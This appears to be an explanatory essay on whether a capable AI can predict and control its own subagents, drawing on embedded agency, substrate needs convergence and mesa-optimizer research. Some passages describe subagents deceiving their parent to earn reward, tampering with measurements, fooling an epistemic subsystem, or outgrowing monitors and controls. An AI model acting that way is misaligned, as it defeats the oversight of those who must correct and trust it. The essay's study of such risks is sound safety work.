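# Can a highly capable AI system predict and control its own internal subagents?

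## What the question asks

A subagent is a part of an AI system that pursues a goal of its own. It may be a worker process that the system starts for one job, a module that developers built in, or a goal-seeking process that arose unplanned while the system was learning. The question is whether a highly capable system could predict what its subagents will do, give them goals that serve its own, and keep those goals in place. Most writing on AI control is instead about people controlling machines.

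The question belongs to a body of theory about agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces this theory with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about his own workings. Emmy, like a capable AI system, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is too small to hold a complete model of it in her mind, and because she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she must also reason about her own parts. Some of those parts may be optimizers, which are processes that search for whatever scores best by some measure. If they grow powerful while pursuing goals other than Emmy's, they become her opponents.

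### Basic terms

The *parent system* is the whole AI system or, if one part assigns work to the others and oversees them, that part. A *subagent* is a part of the parent system, or a process it starts, whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. This definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which something counts as an agent if we can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires. An agent in this sense need not be conscious. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on how AI systems might split agency into separate components, gives cats and countries as examples of agents. A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own parts, which it uses to predict their behaviour.

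*Control* of a subagent means keeping its behaviour within the range that the parent system's goals require. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. On this account, nobody ever has absolute control, and a party can control one goal but not another. It therefore makes sense to ask how reliably a parent system controls its subagents, and in which respects.

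Chin and colleagues give a usable test for the *alignment* of a subagent. Two goals are aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if acting on one puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other if it makes no difference. For example, a delivery company has no reason to care that one of its drivers wants to learn the guitar in the evenings, even though the company doesn't share that goal. So an aligned subagent need not share all of the parent system's goals, as long as its goals fit the parent's where their work overlaps.

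*Value drift* is a gradual change in the goals a system or subagent acts on, away from those it started with. Alignment can also fail without drift. Suppose the company tells a driver to take a load over a certain road by noon, and snow closes the road. The driver's goal hasn't changed, but it no longer serves the company, which has to set a new one.

### Where subagents come from

A *designed subagent* is one that the parent system or its makers created on purpose for a known task. Developers already build these routinely. *Building an internal agent*, an account of a company's in-house system, describes subagents that are each defined in a short configuration file. The file contains a prompt with instructions and a list of the tools the subagent may use, unless the subagent inherits all of its parent agent's tools. A fraud checker that developers build into a payments system would count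 too, if its behaviour were rich enough that it made sense to describe it as pursuing a goal.

Designing a subagent doesn't guarantee that it will behave well, even if the parent system knows exactly what it is creating. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world, notices that it needs money, and starts a subagent that cares only about making money. The two agents' goals now conflict. The subagent may propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would wreck the world for the sake of more.

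An *unplanned subagent* arises through learning or search without anyone specifying its goal. Suppose a parent system searches through millions of candidate programs for a way to cut its electricity bill, and keeps whichever gives the lowest meter reading. The winner might be a simple rule that switches things off at night. It might also be a program that plans ahead, and its goal could be a low meter reading by any means, including tampering with the meter. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search can produce such a subagent whenever it covers a space rich enough to contain agents. The case theorists discuss most is the mesa-optimizer, an optimizer produced by another optimizer.

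A *successor* is a later or modified version of an agent that takes over the original's work. For example, an AI system creates a successor when it trains a stronger version of itself and then hands over its tasks. Demski and Garrabrant describe an odd balance of power in such a handover, in which the first agent decides everything about what the successor will be, but the successor is much more intelligent.

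Some theorists use "subagent" for both an agent's parts and its later selves. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical treatment, applies the term both to a football player within a team and to an agent that has just bound itself not to take some action, since the bound agent is a version of the earlier one with fewer options. Treating these as one concept may well be justified mathematically, but the difference matters a good deal for control. A parent system runs alongside its parts, so it can keep watching them and perhaps stop them. It may no longer be running once a successor has completely taken over.

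### What it would mean to predict a subagent

A parent system might run purchasing for a large manufacturer through 1,000 subagents. If each subagent takes 100 consequential steps a day, together they take 100,000 a day, or 36.5 million a year. A consequential step changes something outside the subagent, such as making a payment, placing an order, messaging a supplier or instructing another subagent. These totals exclude any subagents that the parent system has not detected.

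Predicting these subagents could mean forecasting each action. The parent system would then need to make 100,000 correct forecasts a day, each before the subagent acts. To do that, it would have to do much of the subagents' thinking itself, which removes much of the reason for having them.

Prediction could instead mean forecasting the result. The parent system might have good grounds to expect that the steel for the March production run will arrive on time and within budget, without knowing which suppliers the subagents will approach or in what order. This is common in organisations. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it is possible to control a goal without controlling all its sub-goals. The delivery company in their example can be confident that the parcels will arrive without settling how each driver drives or unloads. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every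 sheep.

Or it could mean bounding what subagents do, for instance by establishing that none will ever pay an account outside an approved list. Such a bound gives the parent system almost no information about what else a subagent will do, but it has to hold at every one of the 36.5 million steps, whereas a forecast of results can be accurate despite many small surprises. Lists of permitted tools are an attempt to set such bounds. A subagent with no payment tool cannot make a payment itself, but it may be able to ask another subagent that has the tool. *Building an internal agent* expresses doubt that giving subagents less access provides much security, and says it adds some friction at best.

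Writers who disagree about whether an AI could predict its subagents often mean different things by "predict". A proof that no system can forecast every action of a subagent as complex as itself would not rule out predicting the limits within which the subagent will act. Reliably forecasting a subagent's results would not be enough if a single forbidden payment could ruin the company using it.

### Forecasting, assigning and keeping a goal

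Besides forecasting what each subagent will do, the parent system has to get the subagent to act on the goal the parent intended, and keep that goal in place as the subagent learns, meets new situations and deals with other subagents. The parent can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. The purchasing system might correctly forecast that a negotiating subagent will overpay to close deals quickly, but have no way to change that. Or it might assign the right goal in January and find in June that the subagent now acts on a different one.

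How hard it is to assign a goal depends on what receives it. Chin and colleagues distinguish a subsystem, which is a working part of the machinery someone uses to pursue a goal, from a sub-entity, which can set its own goals. In a delivery company, a truck's brakes are a subsystem and its driver is a sub-entity. A party has to choose its subsystems' goals carefully, but setting them is trivial because it can configure the parts as it likes. It can't rewrite a sub-entity's goals at will. The company can instruct, pay and dismiss the driver, but he still decides for himself how to respond to an instruction.

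An AI subagent resembles a mechanical component in some ways and a person in others. A parent system can replace a subagent's written instructions instantly, much as it would configure a subsystem. But if the subagent is a trained language model, its instructions are only one influence on its behaviour, and the tendencies it picked up in training remain after the instructions change. In that respect it is more like a new employee with a job description. Unlike an employer, a parent system may also be able to alter the subagent's internal settings directly, but this is useful only to the extent that the parent system understands what those settings do.

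Removing a subagent's autonomy altogether would simplify matters, but the subagent could then handle fewer situations. Chin and colleagues call the range of situations a system can handle its variety, and they describe a trade-off between variety and alignment. For example, a driver who must follow a fixed route is easy to keep in line but useless when the road closes. Letting him choose the route solves that problem but also gives him more room to serve his own ends. A parent system that delegates because it wants help with unforeseen problems therefore has to leave at least some of its subagents some discretion.

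### Whether the parts are agents

The question assumes that the parts of an AI are agents, and there are good reasons to doubt this. *Decomposing Agency* lists four features that agents generally have: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of their situation, and the capacity to plan. A component can have one of these without the others. Google Maps, for example, plans routes but has no goals of its own. A capable AI could consist largely of such components, with only the whole system being an agent, in which case many of its "subagents" would be tools. However, the essay acknowledges that it may be difficult to build strong general-purpose planners without their becoming somewhat goal-directed.

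People have raised the same doubt about human minds. Hunger and the wish to sleep compete for control of what a person does next without needing to plan against each other. Planning seems to take most of the mind at once. The parts of an AI might likewise push it toward different actions without any of them planning against the others.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues the opposite, that agents made of agents are common. His examples are corporations, states and perhaps AI systems whose training made one part lean towards helpfulness and another towards harmlessness. He counts something as an example if it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection of agents into a single larger one, and that the field lacks a good mathematical language for such cases.

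One recent attempt at the mathematics shows how slippery the notion is. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, where a higher probability means that the agent favours the outcome more. Subagents combine by multiplication:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

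Here P(o) is the probability that the whole agent gives to outcome o, P₁ to Pₙ are the subagents' probabilities, and the exponents are weights that sum to one. The sign ∝ means that we rescale the products to sum to one. Lee and colleagues prove that, under this rule, any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents.

An agent that chooses tea, coffee or water with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent can be described as a combination of two equally weighted subagents, one at roughly 67, 20 and 13 per cent and the other at 33, 40 and 27. Infinitely many other pairs would give the same agent. Finding a set of subagents that reproduces a network's behaviour is therefore no evidence that they exist as separate mechanisms inside it, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that theirs must match any identifiable circuit. A parent system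 modelling itself likewise cannot identify a unique set of subagents from its behaviour alone, and would have to examine its internal mechanisms. Another theorem by Lee and colleagues, which is relevant to alignment, shows that an agent can gain by joining a larger group while one of its own subagents loses.

The doubt about whether a part is really an agent is strongest for the inner workings of a single trained network. It is much weaker for a worker process with its own instructions, its own tools and a long task to finish, because describing such a process as having goals plainly helps people predict what it will do. If some part turns out not to be an agent, the parent system still has to make it reliable, but that is more familiar engineering, because a faulty part without goals does not work around the repair.

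### Four answers

Supporters of substrate needs convergence, the theory set out in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, hold that no system can keep its parts to its goals, because selection among those parts will eventually favour their own growth over any goals that people gave the AI. A more moderate view is that a parent system can manage the subagents it designed but not the unplanned ones, whose goals nobody chose. Others expect a sufficiently capable AI either to solve the problem or to avoid creating it. One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the convergence theory, objected that control should be easier for a superintelligence, since building protections takes intelligence. Some theorists think that trust does not require prediction. They look to Vingean reflection, a way of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot foresee, using general facts about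 how it chooses.

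## The argument that no system can keep its parts to its goals

The most pessimistic answer, substrate needs convergence, is a theory about selection, so it does not depend on whether an AI's parts are agents. Selection can favour a part that has no goals, just as it favours a weed whose seeds travel further. Forrest Landry developed the theory, and Remmelt Ellen, who works with him, has presented it to AI safety researchers. Ellen also helped to edit the 2024 summary *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which is the easiest introduction to the theory.

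A substrate is the material a system is made of, such as silicon and metal for a computer. Its needs are the conditions in which that material can last, work and multiply. According to the theory, parts that happen to bring about those conditions will become more common.

The theory treats an AI as a population of components. Even if the AI as a whole has good intentions, its parts may not carry them out. People who picture a superintelligent AI as one very clever robot often expect it to cooperate with humans, or else to fly off into space and leave them alone. *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian*, a later post in the same series as the summary, finds some appeal in that hope as long as the AI is pictured as a robot.

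*Substrate Needs Convergence* also restricts the theory to AI systems complete enough to form self-sufficient machine ecosystems that persist over time. The purchasing system with 1,000 subagents is not self-sufficient, since people make its chips, supply its electricity and can shut it down. It can still illustrate the early steps of the theory, which describe processes that could begin in a much smaller system.

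### The steps

The argument has nine steps, and the first six concern an AI's hold over its own parts:

1. Any system, however intelligent, can only partly sense, model and simulate its surroundings, and can only partly evaluate and act on them.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
3. Among these effects, some new parts will eventually act in ways that favour growth more than the AI intended.
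4. Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Protecting the goal-serving parts from this selection takes more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, goals that serve the parts' own needs replace the original goals in increasing proportion.

According to the last three steps, machines and living things need incompatible conditions and machines have the advantage, so the AI's growth eventually destroys all biological life.

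Few people dispute the first step, since sensors pick up noise and every model leaves something out. Chin and colleagues, who also think that control is never absolute, cite Di Nucci's argument that more control in some areas tends to go with less in others. But they take this as a reason to define control less demandingly, whereas Landry and Ellen take it as the reason an AI will eventually lose control.

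The second and third steps need variation among the parts. Random damage can cause it, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, but parts also vary when they learn new code from their inputs, when hardware is assembled slightly differently, or when existing components connect in a new way. Suppose that after an update, one of the purchasing subagents starts leaving notes on its methods in a shared folder, which new subagents read before they begin work. Some of them copy its methods, including the habit of leaving notes, so the habit spreads even though nobody chose it and no subagent is trying to spread it. If the notes also recommend asking for more computing time, the subagents with the habit will grow as well.

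The fourth step is ordinary natural selection, which needs only a small advantage. If one subagent in 1,000 carries the habit, and carriers multiply 1 per cent faster each week than the rest, they will make up half the population in just over 13 years. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes about 17 months. But the habit spreads only if its advantage is greater than whatever opposes it. A parent system that found and removed about 1 per cent of the carriers each week would stop the slower spread.

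It also matters who does the copying. If the parent system alone decides which subagents to copy, it is like a dog breeder, and the subagents it prefers multiply. Ellen draws a similar contrast between aircraft, which people build and can therefore select to suit human needs, and a self-sufficient AI, which would produce its own components. A parent system can still choose badly, as a breeder can. If it copied whichever subagents reported the largest savings, it would end up with subagents that are good at reporting savings but not necessarily at making them.

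In the sixth step of the argument, growth begins to displace the original goals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* allows that new goals may at first be added to the old ones and replace them only later. To show how this could affect the parent system's own values, it gives the example of toxoplasma, a parasite that changes its host's behaviour in ways that help the parasite spread. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, and the parasite reproduces in cats. The equivalent in an AI would be value drift that spreads because of what it makes the AI do.

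### Why control might always fall short

The fifth step claims that an AI could not catch its troublesome parts in time to keep them in order. Without this step, the earlier ones could all be true and an AI could still control its parts. According to the summary, the control an AI needs differs in kind from the control it can have, so more effort or better allocation of resources will not close the gap.

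Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system senses what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with its goals, and corrects the difference. An effect missed at any stage goes uncorrected. He and Landry give several reasons why a parent system could never fully control its own parts this way.

Ellen argues that monitoring one part of a system takes several others. A circuit running on a chip has innumerable tiny effects on its surroundings, and on this argument, tracking even some of them requires a collection of other circuits, whose own effects need monitoring in turn. If each part needed three monitors, 1,000 parts would need 3,000 monitors, which would need 9,000 more, and so on without end.

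The regress is a good argument against tracking everything, but a much weaker one against checking one thing. A program that blocks payments to accounts outside an approved list can be far simpler than the subagent trying to make the payment, and it works whatever the subagent's reason for the payment. Supporters of the theory can answer that such a check protects only against dangers that someone thought to list. This is true, but the parent system's problem is then to find the right things to check, and the regress doesn't show that it can't find them.

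A more intelligent AI generally needs more components, and Ellen argues that the ways in which components can affect one another grow much faster than their number. Among 1,000 subagents there are 499,500 possible pairs, and among 2,000 there are 1,999,000. The number of possible groups of any size grows exponentially. On this view, adding intelligence makes the control problem worse, because each addition creates more interactions than it can supervise.

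Designers can prevent many of these interactions by limiting which subagents can exchange messages. If each of 1,000 subagents can exchange messages with only ten others, there are 5,000 links, and doubling the number of subagents only doubles the number of links. But subagents can still interact in ways the designers didn't plan, because they also affect one another through their actions in the outside world. For example, two subagents that never exchange messages may bid for the same steel and drive up its price.

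Correction also comes late, because checking a piece of code takes much longer than running one step of it. The code may already have done something by the time the check is complete. The purchasing system runs 100,000 steps a day, so a monitor running one hour behind would reach each problem about 4,200 steps late. Ellen thinks the AI couldn't pause everything while it checks, because the inspecting part belongs to the same machinery, and because some effects of a new piece of code appear only when it runs alongside the others. But a parent system can hold back a payment until a check is complete, even if it can't suspend all of its own thinking. This takes time, and it works for actions the system knows to be risky.

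The last and most important reason is that evolution works without any knowledge of which effects matter. *Lenses of Control*, the sequel to the summary, argues that an AI would not settle into good behaviour even if it began with good goals and kept correcting its own side effects, because selection is a stronger force than any engineered goal. On this view, selection acts on every aspect of a system all the time, and any flaw in the controls will let it work against them. It has a great deal to act on in an AI whose many parts each learn something different in unfamiliar surroundings.

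Ellen makes the same point by arguing that the set of effects a control system can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct is always smaller than the set that selection can act on. This seems right, but it doesn't establish the fifth step, which also requires something outside the smaller set to grow until it displaces the AI's goals, and to stay outside the set while it grows. Growth on that scale is hard to hide. A part that takes over a tenth of an AI's processors, for example, will use a lot of electricity, which the AI could monitor even if it monitored nothing else about its parts.

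A better version of the argument is that the parent system might see the growth and welcome it. If the expanding parts also make the AI more robust or productive, the parent system may mistake them for a success. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* raises this possibility when it compares some changes to healthy microbes spreading through a body. The parent system's judgement would then fail even though its sensors worked. That could happen, but it depends on how well the AI understands its own interests, which the limits on sensing and modelling do not settle.

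Another argument is based on chaos. A gas is predictable in bulk because the random movements of its atoms average out, so one can forecast its pressure without following any atom. The equations for three bodies orbiting one another are easy to simulate, but tiny errors in measuring where the bodies start grow exponentially, and the forecast soon becomes useless. If the world an AI acts on is more like the three bodies than the gas, the AI's simulations will fail in the same way.

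However, a chaotic system can sometimes be controlled even when its long-term behavior can't be predicted. Engineers keep spacecraft on unstable orbits by measuring their position and firing small thrusters every few weeks, though they couldn't forecast the path years ahead without those corrections. A controller needs to notice errors and correct them faster than they grow. Chaos makes this harder, and impossible in some systems but not all.

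### Cancer, jets and ploughs

Cancer is the theory's most vivid support. A body's cells normally serve the body, and the immune system suppresses most of those that begin to multiply at its expense, but some resist suppression and kill the host. So a system with well-tested defences can lose control of parts that originally served it, without any of them planning it.

The summary leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse than a body. An AI's intelligence might make it better at finding rogue parts, while its size and complexity might make it worse. Growing parts may also help the AI to survive, whereas a tumour never helps a patient. Evolution gave animals immune systems because animals that fought off disease left more offspring. Ellen argues that selection would instead tend to remove the controls that hold an AI to human goals, because they limit its growth.

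That would be a serious disadvantage for an AI that had to compete with less restrained rivals. It is less clear why it would matter to an AI with no rivals. Such an AI would lose its controls only if its own parts disabled them. Cancer is evidence for both sides, because the body sometimes fails to stop it, but usually only after decades of success.

*Lenses of Control* answers the sceptics differently, by separating two kinds of control. In *wide-to-narrow* control, a designer understands the whole domain, picks a goal within it, and builds something that reaches the goal with small deviations. Engineers do this very well when they stop jet aircraft from crashing. In *narrow-to-wide* control, the designer sees only a small part of reality but must manage far-reaching consequences that nobody thought through. Nobody has managed the wider effects of jets nearly as well, including their harm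 to society and the influence of military uses on later designs.

The plough, a more striking example, gave farmers more food and was an important factor in the growth of dense populations, ruling elites and large-scale war. Those changes created new demands that drove further inventions. Although the people who made ploughs could control the tools themselves, they had no control over how ploughs affected the world or later generations of toolmakers.

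Because of this distinction, when critics point to low failure rates in engineering, supporters reply that they were never talking about that kind of failure. Keeping subagents to their goals resembles the kind of control that engineers are good at, until the subagents' actions start to affect the subagents themselves. The wider kind of control then becomes relevant. If the purchasing subagents' bargaining drives small suppliers out of business, the subagents will be learning from a market with a few large suppliers, and may pick up habits that nobody tested. A parent system could miss these habits even if it inspected every subagent on the day it started.

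### The quarrel over the fifth step

In the comments under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, both supporters and critics name the fifth step as the main point of disagreement. The writer accepts that the rest of the argument fails without it.

The reader who expected a superintelligence to find control easier granted that some error is almost inevitable, but denied that small errors must compound until the system fails. People run many complicated systems with very low failure rates. They also keep their systems below their limits and add backups so that errors cancel out.

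A defender of the theory replied with the example of Boeing, one of whose 737 Max aircraft lost a door panel in flight. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier fatal crashes to learn from. The defender imagined that a worker might have been distracted by a text message and forgotten the bolts, and that an inspector having a bad day might not have looked. He wrote that control works "usually, for most kinds of problems, most of the time", but fails wherever nobody thought to look, and that adding another layer of control doesn't reveal those gaps.

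The example shows that small errors can combine into a large one, but the reader disputed only that they must keep building up. The aftermath of the Boeing accident rather supports him, since the aircraft landed safely and the American regulator grounded others of its type until airlines had inspected them. The reply's point about relevance is stronger. A model can be accurate in everything it includes and still omit what matters, and an AI that keeps learning will keep changing what matters. Ellen similarly accepts that error correction works very well for stored bits, and that backups work in aviation, where the software isn't constantly changing, but he doubts that either would work for an entire automated economy. How far error correction extends is an empirical question, and the comments offer little evidence about it.

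Another reader found the argument plausible but suspected that it needed infinite time. He thought the failure would come soon enough to matter only if the AI were an "incompetent superintelligence" that neglected to monitor its own parts. The summary's writer agreed that the AI would not be competent enough to keep its effects within its original values, but said this was because no system could do so, however it used its resources. He added that the theory does not rely on infinite time. Landry has estimated that selection among an AI's components would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. The reasons offered include the speed at which software spreads and hardware multiplies. These are good grounds for expecting the components to evolve faster than animals do, but they aren't enough to derive a figure.

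The reply about competence is consistent, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts the fifth step, because it assumes that step. The same is true of a formula that the summary's writer offered in a later discussion:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive values being good. The exponent a is the rate at which the power of its controls grows with capability, and b is the rate at which the things needing control grow. If a is 2 and b is 3, an AI with a capability of 2 has an effect of −4, and one with a capability of 10 has an effect of −900. The effect is positive only below a capability of 1, and the writer thought an AI that weak could not prevent anyone from building a stronger one. If b is smaller than a, the effect is positive above a capability of 1 and negative below it. The dispute is about which exponent is larger. The writer said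 that the case for b being larger rests on control theory he could not follow.

The same discussion produced a proposal for raising a. An AI could build 100 layers of defence, so that if one malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it and the AI would replace it. Selection would have to defeat all 100 at once. This objection is strong if the layers fail independently, but much weaker if they share a blind spot, as they may well do if one system designed them all.

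Another objection was that an AI that cared about people would work out the theory itself and shut down before it became dangerous, like a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill his neighbours. The summary's writer thought this might work for an AI still inside a laboratory, but that a shutdown could make matters worse if the AI had already spread around the world, because the parts hardest to shut down would survive.

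It also isn't obvious why the fifth step should apply only to AI, since it covers systems of any type. Companies, armies and human bodies all have parts that could grow at the expense of the whole. *Lenses of Control* responds to a version of this objection, that the argument would equally prove that humanity must destroy itself, by saying that humans have a reason to hold back because they depend on the living world. That may explain why humans would spare the biosphere, but not how a company keeps its departments roughly to its purposes for fifty years, which is closer to what a parent system has to do.

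The argument depends heavily on how good the control has to be. *Position Paper* (2025), an essay on what it calls bounded alignment, claims that nobody could completely align a generally intelligent agent with human wishes, even in principle. It says the most one can expect is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Someone can accept that claim and still reject substrate needs convergence, because the fifth step requires imperfect control to get worse until it fails, and imperfect control may be stable.

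### Whether anyone has proved it

Some researchers working on the theory have claimed that it is provably true. The summary's writer claims only that it is plausible and declines to say whether he believes it. When a reader asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, one of Landry's collaborators asked for patience and said people would need to understand the argument's overall shape before a formal version could help them.

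Landry has written his reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and his own analytical language. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators from late 2024, his colleagues acknowledge that other researchers cannot check it in that form and that no theorem in mathematical notation exists. Their comparison with Gödel's and Bell's theorems, which also took time to win acceptance, doesn't help much because Gödel and Bell had published proofs for others to examine. The project aimed to draft a paper by April 2025, but it doesn't appear to have produced a published proof.

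The planned proof starts from a toy model that Landry distilled from his argument over five conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. In the model, the AI and its control system are both functions that turn strings of yes-or-no inputs into outputs. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness", which is how thoroughly they mix their inputs. For example, a machine with 20 switches might be safe whenever more than half of them are on. It has over a million possible settings, but a controller can make it safe simply by turning switches on. If flipping any switch could change the machine from safe to unsafe with no pattern, the controller could only try settings one at a time, and with 40 switches there are more than a trillion. The aim is to find the limits on a controller's ability to keep such functions producing a desired output as they become more complex and more hashy.

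Such a theorem would be useful because it would make the fifth step precise. At present, nobody has given a unit for comparing the control an AI needs with the control it has. But someone would still have to show that real AI systems and their surroundings are hashy enough for the theorem to apply. There is some reason to doubt this, because a learner can generalise only where similar inputs tend to have similar results, so an AI in a thoroughly hashy world could never have become capable. The proposal also leaves for later the claim that uncontrolled effects would converge on growth and extinction. Proving that an AI cannot fully contain its effects would not by itself show that its parts will replace its goals.

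Supporters can fairly say that the other side has no proof either. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has complained that AI safety researchers assume the control problem is solvable, although to his knowledge nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it is. He thinks they should first find out whether the problem belongs to a class of unsolvable ones, as computer scientists normally do. This lack of proof is a good reason to study impossibility arguments seriously and to be wary of anyone who promises that a sufficiently intelligent AI will manage its parts, but it doesn't support the fifth step.

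## The argument that designed subagents are manageable and unplanned ones are not

Landry and Ellen's argument covers every part of an AI, however it arose. Demski and Garrabrant make a narrower claim. They think a system might fairly easily align the subagents it creates on purpose. But they don't think any system can create all its parts on purpose, and they know of no reliable way to align the rest. They call the problem of building one agent out of parts that don't work against each other *subsystem alignment*, and they regard it as unsolved rather than insoluble.

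### Subgoals, pointers and search

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent's parts might work toward different goals. The first is that large tasks have to be divided into subgoals. A system that builds houses might give the stairs to a subagent, and if that subagent cares only about stairs, it may propose a grand staircase that leaves no room for a kitchen. The system needs a subagent that cares about stairs only in the context of houses. It could give the subagent the whole goal of building a good house, but then it would contain a second house-builder and would have saved no work.

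The subagent therefore has to work from a pointer, Demski and Garrabrant's term for something smaller than the full goal that still refers back to it. Pointers are the second source of conflict, because the parent system usually rewards some sign that the work is done. If a subagent is rewarded whenever the parent believes the stairs are sound, it can earn the reward by building sound stairs or by misleading the parent. It is difficult for the parent to ask for "do X" and not "convince me that you did X" without passing on the entire goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

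Evidence about a subagent is more useful if it comes from a source the subagent doesn't control. Demski and Garrabrant discuss work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on learners whose reward signal is sometimes corrupt. Such a learner can be misled if its only feedback about a situation comes from that situation. With feedback from elsewhere too, it can work out the correct values even when some of the signals are wrong. A purchasing system could apply the same idea by judging a negotiator on warehouse counts and bank records instead of the negotiator's own reports.

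Demski and Garrabrant suspect that subgoals and pointers are manageable when people design a subagent completely or an AI deliberately starts one, provided the designer knows how to avoid misalignment by design and how to delegate goals robustly. However, they list robust delegation as an open problem elsewhere in the same work. Few subagents are completely designed, either, since one that runs on a trained language model keeps the tendencies it picked up in training.

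The third source of conflict is search, which explains why no system can design all its parts. At some point a problem-solver doesn't know how to divide a problem any further and has to rely on trial and error. In machine learning, for example, it is easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the translation system. Likewise, the purchasing system may not be able to write down rules for recognising a supplier that is about to fail. It can train a network on past failures and keep the version that predicts best, but it hasn't chosen how that network reaches its predictions.

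If the problem is hard enough and the search is powerful enough, the search may select a solution that itself runs a search. Misalignment can then arise in two ways instead of one. The measure that guides the original search may differ from the parent's goal, and the solution's goal may differ from that measure.

### When one part outgrows another

Designed subagents can also come into conflict if one becomes much more capable than another. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with an *epistemic* subsystem, which tries to form accurate beliefs, and an *instrumental* subsystem, which uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes too capable relative to the epistemic one, it may find it easier to fool the epistemic subsystem than to change the world. They concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents isn't very realistic.

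The epistemic subsystem could also be the one that is too strong. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), one of the online posts that became *Embedded Agency*, a reader asked how that could happen. Garrabrant answered that the subsystem might introduce small errors into its picture of the world to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying whatever was surprising. He thought this unlikely in practice. David Manheim, another commenter, gave a more ordinary example: a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour would injure or kill them shouldn't collect data to find out.

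Demski and Garrabrant draw a requirement from such cases that they call *robustness to relative scale*, meaning that a design must not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. Some existing systems, such as generative adversarial networks, fail this requirement. They train one network to produce convincing fakes and another to spot them, and if either becomes too strong, the training signal disappears. Similarly, a parent system shouldn't rely on outsmarting its subagents without a good account of why it always could. An auditor that catches dishonest negotiators because it is cleverer than they are may stop working when the parent upgrades the negotiators.

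What a system can observe matters as well as how strong it is. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the same discussion that the epistemic subsystem in the example can't see the agent's actions. With that information, it could easily tell an agent that was improving the world from one that was tampering with the evidence. A parent system that logs its subagents' actions may not need to be cleverer than they are to catch many kinds of deception.

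### Why a learned goal tends to be a stand-in

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard account of optimizers that arise through search. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. The *base optimizer* is the process that produces a network, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its score. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer with its own objective, it is a *mesa-optimizer*.

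Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it, and they warn against treating the term as a synonym for "subagent". The network becomes a subagent when a larger system trains it and uses it as a part, as the purchasing system does with its failure predictor.

Training won't always produce a mesa-optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that learns the game has no need to search. To show when searching pays, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which training chooses x to maximise

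(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total training effort, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates left. N is the number of different situations the network must handle, x is the amount of searching the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) is the part of P used to give it that ability. Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and 500 of them are needed to produce a network that can do 20 bits of its own searching. With 10 situations, training alone supplies 100 bits to each, while the searching network gets only 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 situations, training alone supplies 10 bits to each, and the searching network gets 5 + 20 = 25. The searching network gets more bits per situation whenever there are more than 25 situations.

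The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is rarely true, but it gives a reason to expect mesa-optimizers where tasks are most varied. As a precaution, a parent system could therefore train many narrow parts instead of one broad one, although the jobs it most needs help with may be the varied ones.

A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the base optimizer's because training selects networks by their outputs, not their objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to find the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well during training. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

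The stand-in may also have an advantage because pursuing it takes less computation. A network can skip much of the work of figuring out what serves the original objective by pursuing something simpler that usually goes along with it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A stand-in can also be simpler to represent. Hunger and pain are closely tied to sensory input, while caring directly about genes would require an inborn model of DNA.

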